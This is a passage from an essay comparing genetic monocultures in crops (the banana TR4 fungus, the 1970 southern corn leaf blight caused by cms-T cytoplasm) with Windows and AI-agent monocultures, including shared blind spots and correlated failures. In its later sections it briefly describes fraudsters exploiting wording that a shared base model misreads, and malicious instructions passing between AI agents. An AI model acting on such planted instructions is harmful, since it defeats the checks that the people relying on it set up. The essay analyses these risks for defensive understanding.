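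Predictions of the banana's extinction are exaggerated. An Ecuadorian university has projected that severe spread could cost the country up to $8.3 billion over 30 years. Averaged over that period, this is a little under 8 percent of Ecuador's current yearly earnings from banana exports. Such a loss would ruin many farmers but fall far short of ending the industry. Panama, which gave the disease its name, has not reported TR4. In July 2026 its agriculture ministry rehearsed the response to a possible outbreak in Bocas del Toro, according to Newsroom Panama's *Fungus That Threatens Banana Plantations* (2026).

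### Resistant variants of a clone

Breeders have found some resistance to TR4 within Cavendish, because even clones vary a little. Growing banana tissue in a laboratory produces occasional mutations, most of them harmful. Over many years, the Taiwan Banana Research Institute planted laboratory-grown Cavendish plantlets in heavily infected fields and kept the ones that survived. According to *Banana threat* (Lee, 2026), Taiwanese farmers have grown the resulting cultivars since 1992, although TR4 is still present on more than 80 percent of the island's banana farms. Exact copies of an AI model don't have this variation, so there would be no resistant copies to select.

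Hou, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Cultivar-specific markers, mutations, and chimerisim of Cavendish banana somaclonal variants*, examined three of the Taiwanese cultivars. One of them, Formosana, appears to have lost one of its three copies of a stretch of chromosome 5 that contains 213 genes. Plantlets of another, Tai-Chiao No. 7, differed from each other. Of the 54 tested, 50 had one pattern of missing DNA and four had another, and the team didn't know whether both kinds resisted TR4. The study shows that the clones differ genetically, but it doesn't establish whether the missing genes caused the resistance.

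Researchers disagree about how useful these bananas are. In 2015 Ordonez and colleagues dismissed the Cavendish variants as partially resistant at best and unsuited to the market. Hou and colleagues rate Formosana as highly resistant and say it is popular with growers in the Philippines and Mozambique. China has its own resistant variety, Zhongre No. 1, which can still become infected and spread the fungus, according to FreshPlaza's *TR4 disease threatens banana production across global markets*.

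Genetic engineers inserted a resistance gene from a wild banana into Grand Nain, a widely grown Cavendish cultivar, and the modified plants resisted TR4 better in field trials. In 2024, Australian regulators approved one such banana, QCAV-4, for commercial growing. Like the Taiwanese cultivars, it is a modified Cavendish that growers would multiply as a clone. If one of these bananas took over the export trade, plantations would be about as uniform as before and would depend on its resistance holding against every strain of the fungus they met.

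## The southern corn leaf blight of 1970

Unlike the cloned crops in the Irish and banana epidemics, US corn in 1970 was a mix of many hybrids, but most of them had the same Texas male-sterile cytoplasm (cms-T). A new race of a familiar fungus was deadly to plants with this cytoplasm. The national harvest was about 15 percent below the forecast, largely because of the blight. Seed companies then stopped using cms-T, and the epidemic was over by 1972.

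### Why seed companies adopted cms-T

A corn plant has male flowers in the tassel at its top and female flowers on its ears. To make hybrid seed, a company plants two inbred lines near each other and lets pollen from one fertilise the ears of the other. The plants that bear the seed must not pollinate themselves, so workers used to pull off their tassels by hand. By the end of the 1930s, all the corn in the Corn Belt, the main growing region in the Midwest, was hybrid, according to UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025). Detasseling enough plants to supply the region with seed took a lot of labour every summer.

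Plants with cms-T make no viable pollen, so nobody has to detassel them. The hybrid grown from their seed must make pollen for the farmer's field to produce grain, so breeders used male parents with a restorer gene, which made the offspring fertile. Seed companies had used male-sterile cytoplasm widely since the early 1960s. Other types were available, but the Texas type became popular because it didn't break down in hot weather, as Shike reports in *When the Corn Died*.

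A plant inherits its nuclear genes from both parents but its cytoplasm, the material around the nucleus, from its mother. Breeders could therefore put cms-T into almost any inbred line. They pollinated a cms-T plant with the line they wanted, then pollinated each generation of offspring with that same line. Each cross passes on the cytoplasm unchanged but halves the share of nuclear genes left from the original cms-T plant, so after six crosses that share averages less than 2 percent.

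This is how a fairly varied crop came to share one weakness. In the spring of 1970, Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, wrote that the many inbred lines in use gave the hybrids genetic variability, but that their cytoplasm was essentially uniform. The nuclear genes weren't very diverse either. According to the National Research Council, hybrids made from six inbred lines covered at least 71 percent of US corn land in 1969. But the shared cytoplasm, rather than the reliance on those six lines, made the crop susceptible to the new race.

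Cms-T was a component of many corn varieties, not a variety itself, just as one base model may be a component of many outwardly different AI agents. Popular accounts often miss this distinction. Sidik's *Next pandemic could strike crops not people*, for example, describes cms-T as a particular variety that replaced thousands of others.

### How the fungus killed the plants

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, have a small set of their own genes. In cms-T corn they have an extra gene, T-urf13, which formed when pieces of two other genes joined. About 88 percent of it comes from DNA that doesn't normally code for any protein, according to *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene*. T-urf13 nevertheless codes for a protein, which biologists call URF13. Dewey, Timothy and Levings (1987), in *A mitochondrial protein associated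 with cytoplasmic male sterility in the T cytoplasm*, made antibodies to the predicted protein and found it only in cms-T corn, in the membranes of the mitochondria.

The first of URF13's two relevant effects is male sterility. Developing pollen gets its nutrients from a layer of cells called the tapetum, which is rich in mitochondria. In cms-T plants this layer breaks down too early, so the pollen fails (*The Genetics, Pathology, and Molecular Biology of T-Cytoplasm Male Sterility in Maize*, 1999). Biologists still don't know exactly how URF13 causes the breakdown. The rest of the plant grows well enough for the trait to be commercially useful.

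The other effect is sensitivity to a toxin. Southern corn leaf blight comes from the fungus *Cochliobolus heterostrophus*, which older papers call *Helminthosporium maydis*. The form long known in the United States, race O, seldom did much damage. The new form, race T, makes a substance called T-toxin, and in a cms-T plant the infection proceeds roughly as follows:

1. A spore germinates on a wet leaf, and the fungus grows into the tissue and releases the toxin.
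2. The toxin binds to URF13 in the inner membrane of the mitochondria.
3. The membrane becomes leaky, so the mitochondria can no longer supply the cell with energy.
4. The cell dies, and the fungus spreads through the dying tissue and produces more spores.

Corn with normal cytoplasm has no URF13 for the toxin to bind to, so it is much more resistant to race T. In *Disease Determinant of Helminthosporium maydis Race T*, Lim and Hooker (1972) tested extracts from infected cms-T leaves on both kinds of corn. The extracts harmed cms-T corn more than normal corn, as did toxin from laboratory cultures and the fungus itself. This was good evidence that the toxin accounted for the difference in resistance.

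The same gene, T-urf13, caused both the sterility and the weakness. When a mutation disrupted it in one line of cms-T corn regenerated from tissue culture, the plants regained their fertility and tolerated the toxin. Breeders therefore couldn't have selected the weakness out of cms-T without losing the sterility that made the seed cheap to produce. Restorer genes made the hybrids' pollen fertile again but left the plants susceptible.

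In September 1970, Clifford Hardin, the US agriculture secretary, told President Nixon that an unforeseen mutation had made the disease stronger. The genetics turned out to be more complicated. Race T has about a million letters of DNA that race O lacks, and *T-Toxin Virulence Genes* describes ten toxin genes scattered in several groups through that extra DNA. Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, found the toxin genes in ancestral species, which suggests that the genes are ancient. If so, the genes used to attack cms-T corn may have existed long before anyone planted it.

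### Early warnings

The first reports came from two plant breeders in the Philippines, who published their observations in 1962 and 1965. As early as 1957, they had seen the fungus severely damage some of their hybrid lines. Those lines came from US inbreds with cms-T. Doyle recounts what happened next in *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (2001), a chapter reprinted from his 1985 book warning about agricultural biotechnology.

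Two American scientists followed up the reports. Donald Duvick of Pioneer Hi-Bred, the largest hybrid corn seed company, wrote in 1965 that he knew of no such difference between cms-T and normal corn in the United States. He suggested that cms-T might slightly weaken plants and that Philippine conditions made this worse. In 1963, Hooker had taken the same inbred lines that failed in the Philippines, with both kinds of cytoplasm, and exposed them to the fungus. The cms-T and normal versions did equally well, and he didn't publish the result. The fungus he used was not race T, so the test couldn't have revealed the weakness.

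A second warning came from a different disease, yellow leaf blight. Gayle Worf, a plant pathologist at the University of Wisconsin, named it after examining unfamiliar symptoms on a seed producer's corn in the autumn of 1967. The disease spread the following spring, which was cool and wet. In the fields where companies crossed their inbreds, the cms-T female plants were badly blighted while the male plants beside them were little affected. Worf and his colleague Deane Arny then planted pairs of inbreds that differed only in their cytoplasm. The inbreds with cms-T were susceptible and the others were resistant.

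Worf presented these findings to seed producers in the autumn of 1968, and suggested a return to normal cytoplasm for seed meant for vulnerable sites. A man at the back of the room stood up and berated him. Worf later learned that he was the chief distributor of inbred seed to the trade. (Worf wrote this account in 2020, more than fifty years after the meeting.)

The yellow leaf blight fungus makes its own toxin, PM-toxin, which acts on URF13 and has exactly the same specificity as T-toxin, according to the Joint Genome Institute. So two fungi became a threat to the same corn within about three years of each other. A susceptible crop covering most of the country's corn land would have favoured any fungus able to exploit it, though the timing could be a coincidence.

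Signs of race T appeared in 1968, when ears rotted on the plant at a few seed farms in Illinois and Iowa. Scientists mistook the rot for a combination of two known diseases. The disease returned in 1969 in scattered fields in Iowa, Illinois and Indiana, and some observers noticed that it affected only certain hybrids. Hooker and his colleagues isolated race T from an Illinois field that September, but seed companies had already harvested the seed that farmers would plant in 1970.

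### From Florida to Minnesota

Observers reported the blight near Belle Glade in southern Florida in February 1970. By the second half of May it had heavily infested southern Alabama and Mississippi, and by 18 June it covered all of Florida and had reached coastal Texas. Moist winds then carried the spores north into Kentucky, Tennessee and eastern Missouri, and on to Illinois, Iowa, Indiana and Ohio. By late August the disease was in Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario, as Bauer describes in *The Corn Blight Problem*.

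Race T could produce a new generation every ten days, so it could go through about 19 generations between mid-February and late August. If each infection had caused two more, a single infection would have led to over half a million in the nineteenth generation. The real rate varied with the weather, and drought held the disease back in the western Corn Belt. Farmers further east had planted before the spores arrived and couldn't change their seed until the following year.

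Terry Williams, who had just joined Pioneer as a research scientist, saw how much the cytoplasm mattered. The company had a new hybrid that it hadn't yet converted to cms-T, and he gave his father enough seed to plant 15 acres near Vincennes, Indiana. The field looked so much healthier than the fields around it that other farmers drove over to ask his father what he had done.

The Department of Agriculture was slow to recognise the danger. On 1 August, with the disease already widespread in the Southeast, it was still predicting a record crop. Two weeks later newspapers reported blight in Iowa, and on 17 August traders in Chicago bought and sold 193 million bushels of corn, breaking a daily record that had stood for 122 years. Some private forecasters expected half the national crop to fail. The department opened the government's corn reserves to calm the market.

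### How large the losses were

Published figures for the damage disagree, largely because they measure different things.

| Published figure | Given by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | Bauer | Harvest compared with the forecast |
| 16 percent | Pataky (2020) | Average yield compared with 1969 |
| 25 percent | Shike | None given |
| About 700 million bushels | Bauer | Harvest compared with the forecast |
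| 1.02 billion bushels | Doyle | None given |
| $1 billion | Doyle | Cost to farmers |

The first figure comes from a forecast of 4.8 billion bushels. The harvest fell short of it by about 700 million, or just under 15 percent. Yield per acre was 71.7 bushels against a predicted 83.1, a shortfall of about 14 percent. Both shortfalls include the effects of drought as well as blight. Pataky, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, compares 1970 with 1969 and says only that race T was largely responsible for the drop.

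The 25 percent figure is probably wrong as a national estimate. In August 1970 the Illinois secretary of agriculture estimated that his state had lost a quarter of its corn, and later accounts may have applied that figure to the whole country. Doyle's figure of 1.02 billion bushels is also hard to accept, because it would be 21 percent of the forecast crop, yet he puts the national loss at 15 percent.

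A loss of a billion dollars on 700 million bushels is about $1.43 a bushel. Iowa farmers who later sued their seed suppliers valued their lost corn at roughly a dollar a bushel, so the billion-dollar total is a round number that depends on the price chosen. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the loss at $6 billion or more in 2015 dollars, and other writers put it at about $8 billion in today's dollars.

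Nobody has cleanly separated the blight's effect on yields from the weather's. Drought makes the blight look worse than it was, but Hooker noted that northern states had unusually good yields that year, which would hide some of the damage. *Blight is right*, a debate on the crop diversity blog agro.biodiver.se, began with a commenter whose colleagues couldn't pick out 1970 on an unlabelled chart of US corn yields. The year is visible once the long upward trend is removed, but the drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993 did more damage. National averages also hide the worst losses. Some southern states lost more than half their corn, and yields of 10 to 15 bushels an acre weren't unusual in badly drained fields.

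Estimates of how much of the crop had cms-T, and was therefore susceptible, also differ, ranging from about 70 to 90 percent. Bauer says 85 to 90 percent, Bruns more than 85 percent, and Shike and Doyle about 80 percent. The plant pathologist J. Artie Browning wrote in 1972 that cms-T corn covered 46 million acres, which is about 70 percent of the 66 million acres of corn grown in 1969. Some of the gap may come from hybrids sold as a mixture of cms-T and normal plants, which researchers could count either way.

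Sidik writes that the corn blight destroyed more calories than the Irish potato blight did. This is plausible, since 700 million bushels is about 18 million tonnes of grain, while Ireland's entire potato crop in a normal year was around 12 million tons, and potatoes are mostly water. Americans barely noticed because they fed much of their corn to livestock, had surpluses from earlier years, and could replace some of the loss with other grains. The biologist H. Garrison Wilkes pointed out that the same failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from corn.

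### Replacing the seed

Hooker and his Illinois colleagues David Smith and Sung Lim had found the cause before the epidemic peaked. The experiments that identified cms-T as the weakness also showed what to plant instead, because the same corn with normal cytoplasm resisted the disease. Breeders could return to normal cytoplasm and hire people to pull tassels again, rather than find a new resistance gene and spend years crossing it into commercial varieties. They couldn't switch immediately, because a seed company needs a growing season to produce seed.

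Companies gained a season by growing resistant seed over the winter in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina, but there still wasn't enough for the 1971 crop. Doyle says there was enough for about 23 percent of it. Shike says there was enough for about half, but her figure includes partially resistant seed. Many Midwestern farmers received blends of resistant and susceptible seed. Some growers paid two or three times the market price for resistant seed on a black market, and thieves hijacked at least one truckload. Others planted grain saved from an earlier harvest. Companies also sold new resistant hybrids without the usual long testing.

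Much of the resistant seed went to places where the blight had been worst or was likely to arrive first. Susceptible seed went to drier or cooler states that had escaped serious damage, such as Nebraska and Minnesota. This was a sensible way to ration scarce seed, but it left a large part of the crop exposed for a second year.

The fungus survived the winter in the Corn Belt and appeared there earlier in 1971 than it had in 1970. By July, observers had found blight in 581 counties in 28 states. But a warm, dry spring had let farmers plant early, and cool, dry weather from mid-July to mid-August slowed the disease while the ears filled. In late August, about 55 percent of the acreage surveyed in the Corn Belt had slight or mild infection and only about 5 percent had severe infection, and yields set a record that year.

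Bauer considers the weather the most important reason for the light losses of 1971, ahead of the change in seed. Infections were worst in areas where farmers had planted very little cms-T corn. Resistant seed had gone to the areas hit hardest in 1970, where more of the fungus had probably overwintered. The pattern still suggests that the partial switch alone might not have prevented a second bad year.

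By 1972 there was enough resistant seed for everyone, and the average yield was 10 percent higher than in any previous year. The country had replaced the defective component of its largest crop about two years after the cause was first clearly identified. South African breeders, however, withdrew cms-T only after an outbreak in 1974, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize foliar fungal pathogens*.

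### A mistake or bad luck?

The epidemic prompted a National Research Council report, *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972), which Hooker co-wrote. The report blamed the epidemic on a quirk in the technology that had made America's corn plants "as alike as identical twins". It also examined other crops and found most of them "impressively uniform genetically and impressively vulnerable". It attributed this to economic and legislative pressures, such as food companies' demand for one kind of crop, which meant that a similar epidemic could happen again.

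According to Duvick (1984), *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve*, they recommended that farmers grow more cultivars of each crop on a large scale, that breeders make those cultivars more genetically diverse, and that governments collect and store more of the world's disappearing crop varieties. Growing more cultivars would not have helped in 1970 if the extra hybrids also had cms-T.

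Later writers drew a harsher lesson. Bruns treats the epidemic as a warning to the seed business never again to narrow a crop's genetics so far. In *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024) object to fifty years of textbooks that present the epidemic as a catastrophic mistake by breeders and seed companies who ignored the dangers of uniformity. They call the epidemic an unusual and unlucky consequence of an advance meant to make seed production more efficient. They also want more credit for the publicly funded researchers who ended it quickly.

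They too attribute the epidemic to the prevalence of cms-T combined with a new race that was extremely virulent on it, and they accept a loss of about 16 percent. Pataky himself told Shike that the blight had taught the industry that "without diversity, we are vulnerable". The disagreement is over whether the people who made the crop uniform should have known better.

There is a good case that breeders couldn't have foreseen this disease. Nuclear genes determined resistance to almost every crop disease then known, so breeders had little reason to worry about a shared cytoplasm. American scientists had followed up the Philippine reports and found nothing. Hooker said in 1971 that the companies had learned of the danger too late to warn their customers or change their methods for the 1970 season. Iowa farmers who sued alleged that company officials had known of the susceptibility before 1969,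 perhaps as early as 1962. But the Iowa Supreme Court dismissed the case as an improper class action, and the later individual suits ended in settlements that covered some farmers' court costs, so the litigation didn't establish what the companies knew.

The Wisconsin trials weaken the defence. Seed for the 1970 crop came from plants grown in the summer of 1969, and Worf had told seed producers the previous autumn that cms-T made corn susceptible to a leaf disease, so they had time to act. In their favour, he was talking about yellow leaf blight and recommended a change only for vulnerable sites. But at least one company, Funk Brothers, did change course. By 1968 it had noticed that the popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable to insects and to some milder strains of blight, and it went back to producing an older kind of hybrid. In October 1970 it had resistant seed to sell, at prices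 17 percent higher.

Balint-Kurti and Pataky are probably right that nobody could have predicted race T. But luck explains much less of the epidemic's size, because the industry had put one cytoplasm into most of the country's corn and kept it there after a disease exposed a weakness in it. Corn breeders didn't stay worried for long. In Duvick's 1981 survey, 5 percent of them thought genetic vulnerability was a serious problem in their crop, and 64 percent thought it was not.

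## The case that identical AI agents repeat the crop problem

Two decades after Duvick's survey, security specialists began to worry about uniform software, borrowing their argument from farming. Researchers now apply the same argument to AI agents, and some also argue that uniform agents can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

### Windows as a monoculture

In the early 2000s, one market research firm put Microsoft Windows' market share at 94 percent and another above 97 percent. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that most of the world's computers were therefore open to the same attacks at the same time. They wrote that the only way to stop this was to avoid a monoculture in operating systems, for the same reasons that farmers should avoid one in their fields. One of them, the security specialist Bruce Schneier, later doubted the argument.

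They thought an attack could threaten a whole society in two ways. It could hit a target that is unique and indispensable, such as air traffic control, or it could cascade from one machine to the next. A government can protect a few unique targets by concentrating money and skilled people on them. It can't do that for millions of home and office computers, whose owners mostly know little about security.

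A spare machine doesn't help against a cascade if it runs the same software as the original. A hospital that keeps such a spare is well protected against disk failure, because two disks rarely fail in the same hour. But a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that gets into the first computer can also get into the spare. Geer and colleagues concluded that only a mix of systems would limit the damage, and compared this to farmers growing more than one crop as insurance against blight.

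Daniel Geer, the lead author, described the mechanism in his 2003 essay *Monopoly Considered Harmful*. An infected computer starts attacking others, much as an infected person becomes infectious. The attack spreads most easily when all machines are identical, because the attacker then only has to find uninfected ones. Uniformity raises the reproduction number by raising the chance of infection per contact, as it does in crops.

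Two recent worms, Nimda and Slammer, gave the argument solid support. Both had spread quickly through Windows machines, and whoever wrote them could be fairly sure what the next machine would be running. Slammer exploited a flaw that had been patched six months earlier, but many users hadn't installed the patch. These were real outbreaks in near-identical software, so the claim about computers didn't depend on the comparison with crops.

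The proposed remedy was weaker. Geer and colleagues wanted no operating system to run on more than 50 percent of the machines in a government or critical industry, and thought this would remove the danger. If a worm picks its targets at random, halving the number of vulnerable machines roughly halves R. That stops a worm whose R was below 2, but a worm with an R of 10 would still have an R of 5 and keep spreading.

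The trade association that published the report had long criticised Microsoft's monopoly, but the argument applies to any dominant supplier. Geer told a reporter that if everyone used Linux, a rival operating system, "it would be just as bad", according to *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*.

### From operating systems to AI models

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed that systems that aren't identical may still fail the same people if they share a component, such as a data set or a model. If several employers use hiring software with the same component, all of them may turn down the same applicant. The corn struck by blight in 1970 is a close parallel, because different hybrids shared a type of cytoplasm that made them susceptible.

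Hammond and colleagues argue that AI agents could repeat the crop problem, because they expect many agents to run on a few similar models. A bias or security hole in one of those models may then affect every agent that runs on it. Even a routine update could cause trouble, since changing one model may change a vast number of agents and applications at once. Separate models could also become more alike if developers train them on text written by other models.

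They recommend using a variety of models, releasing updates gradually and watching for agents that behave alike. This is only one of the risks they describe from groups of agents, and they acknowledged in 2025 that most of those risks had not yet emerged.

The most extreme version comes from finance, where *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the failure correlation of agents on one base model near one, meaning that they almost always fail together or not at all. A bank normally expects its worst losses not to come all at once, so it can set aside less than their sum. With a correlation near one, it would need the full sum, which is $100 million for 100 agents that could each lose $1 million. Assuming such a high correlation is cautious, but it gives little weight to the differences in instructions, tools and random sampling between copies.

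### When agreement looks like confirmation

Companies that use AI agents often have several of them check the same work, expecting that they won't all make the same mistake. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that agents running on the same or similar models can do exactly that, a failure they call "monoculture collapse".

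In one invented example, a bank uses five agents to detect fraud, each with its own job, such as monitoring transactions or scoring risks. All five are adapted from the same base model. Fraudsters discover a kind of wording that the base model consistently misreads, and all five agents pass the fraudulent payments with high confidence. The fraud continues until human auditors notice it.

Suppose each of the five agents misses one fraud in ten. If they fail independently, all five miss the same fraud only once in 100,000 cases. If they always miss the same frauds, all five miss one in ten, so the other four agents add no protection beyond what the first provides.

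Reid and colleagues distinguish monoculture collapse from conformity bias, in which agents adopt and reinforce a mistake sent by another agent. The five fraud agents would fail even if they never exchanged a message, so monoculture collapse is a common-cause failure, like frost damage to a crop.

They suggest testing for a shared blind spot by giving every agent the same transactions, including kinds of fraud the agents haven't seen before. If the agents sometimes disagree about familiar frauds but all approve the new ones, they probably have one. The testers need to know in advance which transactions are fraudulent, because agents also agree when they are all correct.

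*Scaling Sameness*, a later explainer from Gradient Institute, says that failure in a monoculture "presents as successful corroboration". When identical agents make the same mistake, a supervisor sees them confidently agree, just as they would if the answer were right. The explainer advises treating unanimous agreement on an ambiguous or novel case as a possible warning sign. In this respect identical agents could be worse than identical crops, because people can see when a field is blighted.

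### A loss without a shock

The fraud example requires a new kind of fraud, just as the corn epidemic required race T of the fungus. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even without such a shock, and even if it is more accurate than each of the judgements it replaces.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can either rank the candidates itself or use a ranking from an outside vendor. The firms' own rankings are independent of each other, while the vendor would give both firms the same, more accurate ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

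The model also needs a rule for how rankings go wrong. One standard rule, the Mallows model, gives each possible ordering of the candidates this probability:

Pr(ordering) = φ^(−d) / Z

Here d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, φ is the accuracy of the ranking (any number above 1), and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are three candidates and only the best is worth anything to a firm. If each firm's own ranking has an accuracy of 2, the correct ordering has a probability of 8/21, the two orderings with one pair wrong have 4/21 each, the two with two pairs wrong have 2/21 each, and the complete reversal has 1/21. The best candidate comes first in the correct ordering and in one of the orderings with one pair wrong, so a firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first with a probability of 12/21, or 57.1 percent. A shared ranking with an accuracy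 of 2.2 puts the best candidate first 60.2 percent of the time.

Each firm's chance of hiring the best candidate depends on what both firms choose:

| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 46.3% | 43.8% |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each firm's chance of hiring the best candidate then falls from 44.2 to 43.8 percent, and the chance that one of them hires that candidate falls from 88.4 to 87.6 percent. This combined chance is highest, at 89.4 percent, when only one firm uses the shared ranking, but the other firm then gains by switching to it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess' paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down because every driver chooses to take it.

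The loss arises after the first firm to hire makes a mistake. That firm misses the best candidate less often when it uses the shared ranking. But when it does miss, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, which is the best candidate 69 percent of the time. A second firm with its own ranking finds the best candidate 73 percent of the time.

In this example the loss is small, and it occurs only if the shared ranking puts the best candidate first between about 59 and 62 percent of the time. If the ranking were less accurate, the firms wouldn't both adopt it, and if it were more accurate, its accuracy would make up for the lost second opinion.

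Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under the Mallows model, for any accuracy of the firms' own rankings and any candidate values, there is a more accurate shared ranking that causes such a loss. They find the same with three candidates and normally distributed errors, and give a case in which the loss is about 4 percent. In a case with three firms, each firm's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under another standard model of errors, sharing a ranking has no effect, and under yet another, a firm can gain by using the same ranking as its competitor. The theorem therefore shows that a more accurate algorithm can make decisions worse, but not that it usually does. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) extends the model to any number and combination of shared and private rankings.

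Crops have no counterpart to this loss. Corn plants don't check each other's work, so a uniform field loses no second opinions. The cytoplasm that corn shared in 1970 was useful to seed companies and did little harm until fungi could exploit it. Without a new disease, a farmer could have grown uniform corn indefinitely, but two firms that share a ranking of applicants may hire slightly worse people every year without noticing.

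The result applies to only some AI agents. Copies of one model that screen applicants for competing employers fit it fairly well, though random sampling might give the employers somewhat different rankings. Copies that pay invoices don't compete for the same few candidates, so this kind of loss doesn't arise.

Identical agents may also do badly when they need to act differently from each other. For example, two delivery agents might want the same loading bay. They collide if both claim it, and the bay stays empty if both give way. If each agent chooses at random with even odds, one of these failures happens half the time. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove in *The Symmetry Trap* that agents which start identical and learn in the same way can get stuck choosing at random like this, because each learning step changes them equally. Differences between the agents free them only if the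 differences exceed a certain threshold.

Their experiments with language models also showed losses. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly found that language models were much better than people at choosing the same action as each other and much worse at choosing different ones. But an instruction giving one agent priority would probably solve the loading bay problem.

### The argument in four premises

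*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns that a quick comparison with agriculture shouldn't convince anyone that algorithmic monoculture is bad. The argument that a model monoculture risks a sudden, widespread failure is easier to judge as four premises, each of which researchers can test without mentioning crops:

1. Shared weakness: copies of one model tend to fail on the same inputs.
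2. Wide planting: one model, or a few similar ones, runs most of the agents that do some important job.
3. A common trigger: an input that causes the failure reaches most of those copies before anyone can stop it.
4. Dependence: people rely on the agents' work and have nothing ready to replace it.

A shared weakness, wide use and a common trigger together determine how many agents fail. If 60 percent of an industry's agents run on one model, a trigger reaches 80 percent of those, and half of the agents it reaches fail, then 24 percent of the industry's agents fail. How much harm this does depends on a fourth condition, how heavily people rely on the agents. Ireland met all four conditions in 1846, while Belgium lost a similar share of its potatoes in 1845 but relied on them much less.

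Supporters of the comparison have some evidence that models share weaknesses. Gradient Institute says its concern was largely theoretical in mid-2025, but it now cites a study of more than 350 language models. When two models in the study both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Those were different models, and copies of one model should match more closely. This evidence still falls well short of establishing a failure correlation near one.

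The claim that most agents will run on a few models is a forecast based largely on the cost of training. Hammond and colleagues note that newcomers had recently built leading models more cheaply, which could spread agents across more models.

Worms showed that a trigger can spread between identical computers. Hammond and colleagues describe experiments in which malicious instructions passed between AI agents, but these don't show that an outbreak would spread through agents in everyday use. Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studies agents in financial markets, points out that earlier research on algorithmic monoculture looked at one-off decisions. In a market, each trade changes the price that other agents see. If copies of one model all sell on the same bad news, the price falls, and the fall may lead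 them to sell again. Blocking messages between the agents wouldn't stop this, because they would still be reacting to the price.

In 2003, Geer and colleagues could already list electric power, food distribution and banking among the activities that ran on computers. Such dependence on AI agents is still largely a prediction. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns of critical functions that all depend on a small number of cloud and model providers, each of which could become a single point of failure. An outage at one provider could stop every agent that relies on it, even if the model had no flaw. The harm would depend on what the agents' users can fall back on. A company whose staff can still do the work would be closer to Belgium in 1845 than to Ireland.

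## The case that the crop comparison misleads

Bruce Schneier helped write the 2003 warning about Windows, and in 2006 he still thought the danger was growing, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*. But in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he raised three objections to the argument: computers running the same software still differ in their surroundings, diversity takes money and expertise, and two or three options are little better than one. Each objection is also relevant to AI agents.

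### The same software in different surroundings

Schneier's example is the Storm worm of 2007, which infected between 1 and 10 million computers, at most about 1 percent of its more than one billion possible victims. Many computers running the same operating system escaped because they had newer antivirus software, stricter firewalls or different updates. AI agents can differ in similar ways. One company may filter the messages its agents read, and another may have a person approve every payment.

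The Storm figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Schneier himself had explained in *The Storm Worm* (2007) that the worm arrived as an email attachment and infected people who opened it, so the low share of victims partly reflects how many people did so. The count is also very uncertain. Schneier had seen estimates from 1 to 50 million, while researchers in Mannheim and at the Institut Eurecom put the number of infected machines online at one time at 5,000 to 40,000. Still, even 50 million would be less than 5 percent of the possible victims.

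A small share of infected machines can also do a lot of harm. Slammer infected 75,000 computers in ten minutes, a tiny fraction of 1 percent of the machines on the internet, yet its traffic measurably slowed the network. *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) describes a debate in which Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, used this against Geer. Charney said that if so few machines could have such a broad effect, the world would need millions of operating systems rather than two. His argument weakens the case for diversity as a cure, but it also makes Storm's low share of victims less reassuring.

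Geer answered the point about surroundings in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (2004). The security specialist Marcus Ranum had argued that there was no monoculture, because his own Windows computer had a bewildering mix of settings, updates and firewall rules. Geer replied that a monoculture requires only that enough machines share a vulnerability, not that they be identical, and that people may not recognise that threshold until they have crossed it. The corn of 1970 fits this description well, because its hybrids varied but widely shared the same cytoplasm.

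Surroundings can still decide whether an outbreak grows. If firewalls and filters stop nine attempts in ten, a worm's reproduction number falls from 8 to 0.8 and the worm dies out. Differences among machines or agents matter only if they involve something the attack depends on. A thousand agents with different jobs and employers may all be open to the same hidden instruction, and if their owners all bought the same filter, it adds no variation among them.

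### What variety costs

A company that runs half its computers on Windows and half on Linux needs more money and expertise than one that runs a single system, though not twice as much, because some of the work overlaps. Schneier thinks one system locked down by experts is far more secure than two systems set up by people who know them less well.

Dave Aucsmith made the commercial version of this argument in 2003, in a reply that the magazine printed beside Geer's essay in *Monoculture*. Companies standardise because it makes computers cheaper to buy, run and maintain. Many also write their own programs, which they would have to develop separately for each system. He pointed out that an airline doesn't fly as many types of aircraft as possible just to guard against a design defect grounding one of them.

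Aucsmith also used biology to argue against Geer. Very different organisms share the same basic chemistry, such as the Krebs cycle, through which cells get energy from food. He thought the cycle became standard because it does the job most efficiently. Computers similarly combine standard interfaces with varied defences, such as firewalls and antivirus programs.

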